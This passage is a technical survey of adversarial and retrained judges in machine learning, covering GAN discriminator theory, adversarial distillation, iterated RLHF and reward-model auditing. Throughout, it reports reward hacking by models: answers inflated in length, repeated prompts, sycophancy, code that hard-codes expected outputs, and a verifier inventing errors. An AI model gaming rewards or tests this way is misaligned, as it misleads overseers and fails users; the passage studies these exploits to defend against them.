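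The generator stops gaining from the artefact once it is as common in the generated images as in the training data. The discriminator penalises the artefact only to the extent that it is more common in the generated images, so a fault in 0.1% of the photographs should also end up in 0.1% of the generated images.

### The score as a density ratio

A little rearrangement turns the formula into a comparison of the two distributions:

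$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The right-hand side is a density ratio, and its logarithm is the discriminator's raw output. That output is 0 for an image equally common in both distributions and about −6.2 for the artefact at 50%. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) derive the same relation from Bayes' rule in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*. They point out that training a classifier to tell two sets of photographs apart gives the ratio, even though nobody can write down the probability of a photograph.

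If a fraction $\pi$ of the training examples is real and the discriminator gives an image a score of $D$, the ratio of real to generated density at that image is $\frac{D}{1-D}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. With ten generated images for every real one, an image that is equally common in both distributions scores 1/11, or about 0.09. Adding more generated images to the training set therefore lowers the scores of all images, even if the discriminator has learned nothing new about what separates generated images from real ones.

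The result also holds for judges that learn from comparisons. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves it for the Bradley–Terry discriminators used in teacher-student distillation. With $\tau$ for the teacher's distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $q$ for the student's, the best score is:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

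The proof works with pairs of answers. The gap between two answers' scores affects the loss when the teacher wrote the first and the student wrote the second, or the reverse. Balancing these two cases makes the gap equal the difference between the answers' log ratios. The constant $c(x)$ is arbitrary because the loss depends only on gaps. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the opposite, A scores $\log 16$, or about 2.77 points, higher than B. Once the student's proportions match the teacher's, the gap is zero.

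### Why the generator moves towards the data

A generator trained against a frozen judge has a linear objective, so its best response is to produce only the top-scoring output. For each fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in $p_g$, but when retraining keeps the discriminator at its best response, the generator minimizes the maximum of all these linear functions. That maximum is convex, and its lowest point can lie anywhere, including at a distribution spread over many outputs.

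To find that point, Goodfellow and colleagues substitute $D^*$ into the value function. With $m$ for the average of the two distributions, the result is:

$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m)$$

Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.21 when half of the generated images contain the artefact and 0 when 0.1% do. A generator that lowers $V$ against an up-to-date discriminator therefore moves its distribution closer to the data distribution, and it can't improve further once the two match.

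The Bradley–Terry judge gives a different distance. The student trains to raise the score itself, and the average of $\log(\tau/q)$ over the student's own answers is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tau)$, which is also highest when the two distributions match.

### What the proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and those updates are small enough. The proof also uses the true distributions, so it assumes unlimited data.

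Real networks break the first condition. The objective is bowl-shaped, or convex, in the space of probability distributions, but training adjusts a network's parameters, where the objective has many other flat points. Goodfellow acknowledges that results depending on convexity therefore don't apply in practice. The original defence was that neural networks of this kind work well elsewhere, so they are a reasonable choice despite the missing guarantee.

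Finite data conflicts with the other conditions. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise the training images and reject everything else, including good new images. Goodfellow lists overfitting and underfitting as the two ways the estimated ratio can go wrong. In practice, as Creswell and colleagues note, the discriminator often gets only a few updates before the generator changes again, so its scores partly reflect an earlier generator. In the example, a discriminator still working from the top row of the table would keep rewarding the artefact after it had become common.

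Even a perfect discriminator can give any score to an input that appears in neither the data nor the generator's output. Where both $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are zero, the formula for the score gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues state that the discriminator need not be defined there. Retraining corrects the score only after the generator has started to produce such inputs, so it removes exploits already in use but does not prevent new ones.

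### A frozen and a retrained judge on the same task

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, by Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, compares the two kinds of judge directly. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), uses a Bradley–Terry discriminator to train small language models to answer like GPT-5-Chat. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In both arms, the student model first learned to imitate those answers for one epoch (a full pass through the data).

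For the frozen judge, the researchers then stopped training the student and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. By the end, the discriminator was well trained to recognise the student's answers as they were at that point. The researchers then froze it and trained the student against it. For the retrained judge, they trained the discriminator alongside the student during the imitation epoch, then trained the two against each other for two more epochs.

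The student with the frozen judge began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. The student with the retrained judge showed no such growth in length. Ye and colleagues describe GAD as stable through thousands of steps. About 1,600 of the roughly 2,400 steps in the full three epochs were adversarial, more than five times as many as the student needed to exploit the frozen judge.

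The density ratio explains the difference between the retrained and frozen judges well. GPT-5-Chat seldom writes 1,300-token answers to ordinary prompts, so once the student writes them often, the ratio for such answers is tiny and a retrained judge lowers their scores. The frozen judge was trained on a student that hardly ever wrote them, so its training did not push their scores down.

Ye and colleagues also measured quality. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then marked both answers out of 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. Average answer lengths, in tokens, are in brackets:

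| Student | Before training | Imitation only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

GAD produced the best score for every student. On three other sets of prompts, imitation alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's average from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's answers in more than half of cases and rejected them in fewer than 30%.

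However, the GAD students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while the students that only imitated stayed close to the teacher's length. A perfect discriminator would have removed this excess, because length is an easy way to tell student from teacher. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its GPT-4o score, considering only checkpoints whose answers were of acceptable length. Retraining the discriminator prevented runaway growth in answer length but allowed a milder increase, which the human-set limit helped to contain.

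*Persistent Negatives* reran GAD on two of the students, as a baseline for a variant that also trains the discriminator on the student's older answers, and used three other language models to score the results. GAD beat imitation for both students under all three scorers. The margin was between 1.1 and 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with more than 1.5 in the original experiment. In one run, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% at the solution described in the proof, so GAD was useful even though training was far from that solution.

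Preparation turned out to matter a great deal. Ye and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the warm-up left out:

| Training | Main test | Other three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Using a retrained discriminator without first warming it up produced worse results than using no discriminator. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance. The student had already learned to imitate the teacher, so the untrained discriminator's feedback carried little information about what the student still lacked. Skipping the student's warm-up caused the opposite problem, because the discriminator could easily distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

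A larger discriminator did not help either. Doubling the discriminator to 14 billion parameters for the 7-billion-parameter student lowered the student's main score from 50.8 to 50.5, and using a 7-billion-parameter discriminator for the smallest Qwen student lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. If larger discriminators are more powerful, these results favour a judge about as powerful as the student over the more powerful checker that Amodei and colleagues proposed, at least for judges that learn by telling two models apart.

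### Retrained judges for images and music

In a second test, *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to score well on PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer. They noticed that PickScore often gave low scores to high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses such images as a reference, with eight per prompt made by another image generator, Qwen-Image. When the generated images score higher on average than the reference images, they take this as a sign of exploitation and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network, using the reference images as good examples and the generated ones as bad.

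The comparison method, Flow-GRPO, used an unmodified PickScore and raised the generator's score from 21.70 to 22.82. Adv-GRPO reached 22.78 on the same original PickScore, but experts who compared the images side by side rated Adv-GRPO's higher in quality in 70% of cases. A KL penalty held the score down to 21.84, barely above the starting point, and the images still looked worse than Adv-GRPO's.

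Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's bias. Experts preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.6% of cases, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for PickScore still somewhat reduced image quality. Their reward curves also show generated images outscoring the reference images throughout training, which is a sign of possible exploitation by the method's own rule.

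Comparing Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO also changes two things at once, because Flow-GRPO's judge is frozen and doesn't use the reference images. A second experiment separates these changes better by giving both judges the reference images and DINO, a general-purpose vision model. The frozen version rewards a generated image for its similarity to a reference image. The retrained version adds a small classifier on top of DINO, which learns to separate generated images from reference images and gets ten updates for every update of the generator. Experts preferred the retrained version's images for quality in 66.3% of cases and for aesthetics in 75.2%. The reference images can't explain this gap, but the form of the reward still differs between the two versions.

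The paper's highest win rate over Flow-GRPO on aesthetics, 85.3%, is for a task in which the generator has to write legible text in the image. This result provides little evidence about retraining, because the judge in that task is a fixed program that reads the text. Mao and colleagues only blended the program's score with a measure of similarity to the reference images.

The later *AdvDMD* (2026) trains its discriminator continuously on generated and reference images instead of waiting for a trigger. It also compares noisy intermediate states rather than finished pixels, which takes less computation.

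A retrained judge can also keep a model from exploiting a frozen one. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, fixed judges score how well a model's chords fit a live melody, and the model exploits them by repeating a few safe chords. The researchers already penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model that alternates between two chords never triggers the penalty. One musician complained that an earlier system trained with the same rule "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Adding a discriminator that kept learning to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones restored the variety without loss of harmony. An otherwise identical model without the discriminator stayed repetitive, even though both models had a KL penalty.

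### Fifteen rounds of retraining that failed

Nguyen and colleagues had tried the obvious defence against their fooling images years earlier. They added images that had fooled a classifier to the dataset as a new class and trained a new classifier on it. Then they ran the evolutionary search again on the new classifier.

On handwritten digits, they repeated this until they had 15 classifiers. They added 6,000 images in the first round and 1,000 in each later one, and by the end the new class made up about a quarter of the training set. Retraining made little difference, as evolution reached a median confidence of 99.99% against the original classifier and 99.15% against the fifteenth. The median fell below 97% only for the fourth and seventh classifiers, at 72.5% and 76.1%, and each time the next classifier was as easy to fool as before. All 15 still misread about 1% of real digits.

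The result was different on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifier only once, with 9,000 fooling images in the new class. The median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class had only as many images as an ordinary class of photographs, and they needed about seven times that number. By Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan's formula, such an imbalance lowers the scores of anything that looks even slightly like a fooling image, so some of the improvement may have come from this broader effect.

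In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues tried the retrained classifier on 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder with the same encoding. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although its training had included no pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the encoding's visual style, which is easy to tell from a photograph. The researchers suspect that this is why retraining worked on ImageNet and failed on digits, where the style stands out less. An attacker using a different encoding might still have fooled the classifier.

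This loop resembles a GAN, since a model searches for high-scoring inputs and the judge then learns to reject them, but here the search goes much further between updates. A GAN's generator takes one small step before the discriminator sees its new output, whereas evolution had 200 generations against each digit classifier and needed only a few to reach 99.99% confidence. Each round was therefore a complete attack on a frozen judge, and it ended in a region that neither the real digits nor the earlier fooling images covered. Half of the images that Nguyen and colleagues added came from the first generation of each run, before evolution had optimised anything, so the classifiers saw fewer real exploits than added images.

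The evolutionary search also did not favour images that resembled the data, because an unrecognisable pattern classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence scored as well as a real digit. In a GAN, the discriminator lowers its scores for images the generator overproduces and raises them for images it underproduces, so the generator can always improve its score by moving towards the real images.

The two kinds of experiment also measure success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a determined search could still find any input that fooled the judge, while Ye and colleagues tested whether the student trained alongside the judge still wrote good answers. A judge can fail the first test and pass the second. In three Atari games, for example, Ibarz and colleagues' reward models worked while they were still being trained but failed against new agents once frozen.

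## Refreshing reward models during RLHF

A GAN needs no human labels for new data. The retrained judges in the distillation, image and music experiments didn't need them either, because their labels came from a teacher's answers, reference images or real chord sequences. RLHF usually has no such source, so when the policy starts to produce a new kind of answer, a person has to compare it with another answer before the reward model can learn how good it is. Developers therefore tend to retrain reward models in a few widely spaced rounds.

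### One round of repeated RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. One round has five steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the earlier ones, or use only the new ones.
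4. They train a new reward model on the resulting data, starting from the same initial checkpoint as before.
5. They pick a starting policy and optimise it against the new reward model.

The first step matters most for limiting exploitation. Optimisation has moved the policy away from the answers the old reward model was trained on, so its scores for the policy's current answers are partly extrapolation. New comparisons add those answers to the training data.

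However, new comparisons give direct information about an exploit only when exactly one of the two answers contains it. If a fraction $q$ of the policy's answers contain the exploit, the share of such pairs is $2q(1-q)$. This is 50% when $q$ is 50%, but only about 2% when $q$ is 1% or 99%, so few new comparisons help when the exploit is rare or nearly universal. A discriminator doesn't have this problem, because its real examples always provide the contrast.

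Christiano and colleagues, working on Atari games and simulated robots, ran the same steps continuously instead of in rounds. Contractors kept comparing clips of recent play while the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. To decide which clips to show, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation to choosing the most useful comparison, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

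### What early comparisons left out in Pong

Christiano and colleagues also tested training without continuing feedback by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the Atari version of this test, a program produced 5,500 labels per run from the real game score.

In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play through extremely long volleys. The researchers concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL rather than provided statically".

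The labels came from the true score, so human error can't explain this result. The more likely cause is the kind of play the labels covered. An agent that has just started learning Pong loses almost every point, so clips from early training show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model could learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad without learning much about winning points.

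The later experiment by Ibarz and colleagues fits this explanation. They also froze a reward model for Pong, but only after it had learned from a whole training run, including the good play near the end, and a new agent trained against it did not collapse. The two setups differ in other ways, such as the demonstrations Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents, but the contrast suggests that the earlier damage in Pong came more from gaps in the reward model's training data than from freezing it.

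The Pong result may not generalise, because Christiano and colleagues used no KL penalty to keep their agent near the behaviour the reward model was trained on. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty when training models to write summaries. They collected several batches of comparisons but trained each policy against a single fixed reward model, and the summaries were good. The penalty may therefore provide much of the benefit that Christiano and colleagues credited to continuing feedback, although larger models and more careful labelling could also have contributed.

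The objection is weaker when training starts from an untrained model. A KL penalty is useful only if the starting model is worth staying close to. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already summarise, but the Pong agent started untrained and had to change its behaviour greatly to play well. Any penalty strong enough to keep it within the range of its early data would have prevented it from learning the game.

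Chatbot developers retrained their reward models even though they had a good starting model and a KL penalty. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai turned to repeated rounds of retraining in 2022 because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers to score them reliably. Bai's group restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in every round. Both this group and the team that built Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 collected new comparisons in roughly weekly batches.

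### Four rounds with a simulated human

Those projects were meant to produce working assistants, so they did not isolate the effect of retraining. Wolf and colleagues isolated it in a small simulation similar to Gao and colleagues'. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers.

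Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers ran four rounds for every variant, with eight random seeds for all but one, which had four. Every 300 steps, they measured the gold score on 2,000 held-out prompts.

They set the strength of the KL penalty to 0.0001. At that setting, a policy 200 nats from its starting point loses only 0.02 points of reward, so the penalty did little to restrain it. The results are therefore better evidence of what retraining does on its own than of what it adds to a strong penalty.

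In the first round, with ordinary RLHF, the gold score fell sharply beyond a distance of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, as long as the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the comparisons for each new reward model:

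| Training data for the fourth reward model | Comparisons | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| The newest round only | 1,000 | Much better than in the first round |
| A sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest round only |
| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

Pooling may have worked best because it used four times as much data, which is the explanation Wolf and colleagues give. Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation without retraining. The other two rows are better evidence for retraining. Those reward models prevented the collapse even though they learned from no more comparisons than the first one did, so it mattered which policies had generated the answers.

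Most variants improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores also didn't show all of the disagreement between the reward model and the gold model. Two judges can give the same average and still disagree about the best-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and spread and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the difference shrank as the policy moved away from its starting point, then grew again at large distances. This happened fastest in the first round.

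The researchers also tried combining the reward models from all the rounds so far instead of pooling the comparisons. With the smaller models, averaging the reward models' scores was not clearly better than using only the newest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and always using the lowest one came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

### Carrying the policy over

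Restarting the policy in every round discards the progress it has made. Wolf and colleagues tested two alternatives. One continued training from the previous round's final policy. The other started from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters, which partly reversed that round's parameter changes.

The first alternative is the closest to a GAN, whose generator is never reset, and it performed worst. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new comparisons. When the policy was restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, it improved every round.

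Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy: long optimisation had left the policy with less variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning makes the better of a model's own attempts more likely, so it can improve the policy only slightly if the attempts are nearly identical. The loss of variety also makes new comparisons less informative, because if almost every answer has the fault, few pairs include an answer without it. Retraining the judge can therefore correct its scores and still leave the policy unable to learn from them.

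Averaging the parameters worked better. The gold score rose steadily on average, more so with the larger reward model, but this method could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

The most reliable version of repeated RLHF therefore works quite differently from a GAN. Developers use the policies from the early rounds mainly to produce examples of what goes wrong, then discard those policies. The final policy starts afresh and trains for 6,000 steps against one frozen reward model. Santurkar and colleagues built their robust image classifier in much the same order.

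### When repeated retraining would settle

A GAN has a solution at which neither network has a reason to change. Wolf and colleagues describe a possible counterpart for repeated RLHF, using a 2020 theory of predictions that alter what they predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that results from optimising a policy against a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the reward model's training loss. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is stable if

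$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\left[\ell(x,y;\phi)\right]$$

If we optimised a policy against this reward model and then retrained the reward model on the policy's answers, we would get the same reward model back.

The theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a point quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally breaks the last condition, because a slight change in scores can lead to a very different best policy.

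How much a small change in reward shifts the best policy depends strongly on the KL penalty. The formula Korbak and colleagues derived for that policy weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. Raising one output's reward by 0.001 therefore multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^{0.001/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight rises by 1%. At the 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, it would grow about 22,000-fold if training ever reached the optimum. Besides keeping the policy near old data, a strong penalty thus makes each round's policy more like the one before, which gives repeated retraining a better chance of settling.

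Even a stable reward model could be wrong about answers that its policy never gives, because the definition of stability doesn't constrain its scores for those answers. A perfect discriminator has the same weakness.

### The tempo of retraining

Goodfellow and colleagues updated their discriminator once for every generator step. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the policy took 6,000 steps between reward models. In the distillation experiments by Ye and colleagues, a student model began exploiting a frozen judge after only about 300 steps. The models and step sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but a policy in repeated RLHF has time to find an exploit and build on it before the next reward model update.

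The work of collecting labels explains most of this difference. Wolf and colleagues used 4,000 comparisons over four rounds. Even one new comparison per policy step would have required 24,000, and a discriminator gets a whole batch of new examples at every update. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, which made continuous labelling practical, but comparing two long written answers takes much longer.

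A judge can be retrained more often when a program supplies the labels. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a judge to mark individual steps of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. A second model is trained to alter correct steps, introducing errors that the judge will miss. A program checks whether each altered step is actually wrong by comparing features such as its numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The two models take turns training, with five gradient updates each. Half of the judge's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the second model.

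Juneja and colleagues then used the judge to guide other language models through mathematics problems. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing judge. But those models did not train against the judge, which only helped choose among at most five candidates for each step. That is mild optimisation compared with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a judge can learn from an opponent at close to the pace of a GAN, but not how well it would then withstand a policy trained against it.

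### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

If labels arrive too slowly to keep up with the policy, developers can look for exploits in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a separate language model to attack a reward model. The method closely resembles the adversarial reward function that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, except that no person labels the results.

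Without a person, the attacker needs some other sign that a high-scoring answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model, trained on different data or in a different random order. With $R_1$ for the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ for the score from the second model, the attacker's reward is:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

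The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of an ordinary answer to the prompt, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacker therefore has to score higher than an ordinary answer on the first model. Once it does, it gains most by minimizing the second model's score, because $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1.

Disagreement between two reward models was informative about answer quality only when it was large. In a simulation with a gold reward model, disagreement barely correlated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but correlated strongly with the quality of the attacker's answers (−0.70). This favors using disagreement to find bad examples over using it as a penalty throughout training.

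The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and human judges agreed that the high-scoring answer was the worse one in 100% of the tested pairs. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle (83%), and its 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation (79%). As an attack, running ordinary RLHF for three times the best number of steps succeeded in only 18% to 24% of pairs.

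To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary answers and marked the ordinary ones as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original data. Each added pair contrasts an answer that contains an exploit with one that doesn't, whereas two answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model often don't differ in this way. They attacked the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

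Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the final policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. It also misses any exploit that both reward models score too highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

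### A second judge that watches for exploitation

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model as it is and trains a separate judge to detect exploitation. This auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. Its opponent, the hacker, is a language model trained to get both a high reward and a high $A$.

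The hacker and the auditor train together, as in a GAN. The auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred in the original data. Its bad examples are selected from the hacker's answers, mainly for scoring higher than the answer people preferred. A second criterion favours answers whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. To keep the hacker from falling too far behind, the researchers eventually update the auditor only when its genuineness ratings for the hacker's recent answers are too high.

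Then they freeze the auditor and run ordinary RLHF with a modified reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

In one test, the auditor gave genuine answers an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer the auditor scores at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one it scores at 0.21 keeps about 4%. This works only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it.

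Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of exploitation. Sycophancy is the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees, length bias is a preference for longer answers, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as writing the expected output into the program. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
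|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy and length while keeping nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Code gaming was two-thirds less common than with ordinary RLHF, but still almost five times as common as before training.

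The last two rows use the same hacker, so the gap between them comes from how each method uses the hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to the retrained reward model being a one-time fix, whereas the auditor checks every answer throughout training. That explanation is incomplete, because the reward model also scores every answer and both judges are frozen during the final RLHF run. How the judges were trained before that run may matter more. The auditor was trained against a hacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model was trained on the finished set of exploits. The auditor also reads the activations directly, which may contain information that the reward model's single score leaves out.

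### How far protection extends to other attacks

Judges gave weaker protection against exploits they had not trained on. Beigi and colleagues trained one auditor on sycophancy and another on length bias. Each was fairly good at recognising the exploit the other had trained on, but neither was much better than chance at recognising code gaming.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar pattern for attacks that edit a text directly. One attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the reward model's score went up. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts on an ordinary reward model. Training on such insertions reduced this to 0.03%, but training on a different attack, which swaps individual tokens to raise the score, reduced it only to 2.0%.

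They then trained a reward model against several kinds of attack together. A long search, with a language model proposing plausible word changes, still made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one in 97% of cases, compared with 99% for the ordinary reward model. But the search needed 83 edits on average, instead of 49.

Even so, the more robust reward model was better to train against, probably because a policy under a KL penalty does not search for exploits nearly as hard as these attacks do. Policies trained on the robust model moved less far from their starting point. Tamber and colleagues also had another language model compare them with policies trained on the ordinary reward model. Under the stronger of two KL penalties, they won 46% of comparisons and lost 40%. Under the weaker penalty, they won 46% and lost 43%.

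### Judges in laboratories' own training

Laboratories have also tried to refresh judges without waiting for people. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that changes continuously during reinforcement learning. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the language model K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against written lists of criteria, called rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instructions. The critic first learned to judge from a mixture of preference datasets.

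The critic's later training data comes from the latest answers K2 gives while training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. These examples come from the current policy and have reliable labels without human work, much as in a GAN. The report describes this as recalibrating the critic "in lockstep with the policy's evolution".

However, the labels cover only the checkable tasks, and Moonshot relies on the critic's improved judgement carrying over to the others. If K2 learned to win essay comparisons by flattering the reader, its answers to mathematics problems would probably not show it, and the new data would not teach the critic to penalise flattery. The fixed rubrics have to catch such exploits. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also describes safeguards outside the critic, including a penalty for answers over a set length and a separate check for answers that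 falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

Rubrics can change during training too. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model examines individual answers from the training run, looks for flaws in the rubric that may have encouraged faults in those answers, and recommends adding, changing or removing a criterion. In one example, a rubric that rewards verbosity led to long-winded answers, and the proposed fix deducts a point from any response longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for a long one.

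A new rule of this kind can take effect without hundreds of labelled examples, and people can read what has changed. But the language model has to detect the fault first. *AMARIS* also divides its criteria into an "anchor" set with fixed text and an "adaptive" set whose text can change. This combines two remedies Amodei and colleagues had listed as alternatives: a reward that responds to the learner and one that the learner cannot influence.

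DeepSeek went furthest in replacing human labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs and a generator to write them. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians graded the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

This first version of the verifier's reward let it earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing errors to justify it. The researchers trained a second judge, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real, and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

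Training then alternated between the two models. In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier, initialized the generator from a copy of it, and trained the generator against the verifier's scores. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs whose errors the verifier could miss on a single reading. Once labeled, those proofs became the verifier's next training data.

Shao and colleagues label a new proof by running the verifier on it many times. Whenever a run reports an error, they run the meta-verifier several times and take a vote on whether the error is real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no run finds a real error, they label the proof correct. They send the remaining proofs to human experts or discard them. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two iterations, and its labels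 agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

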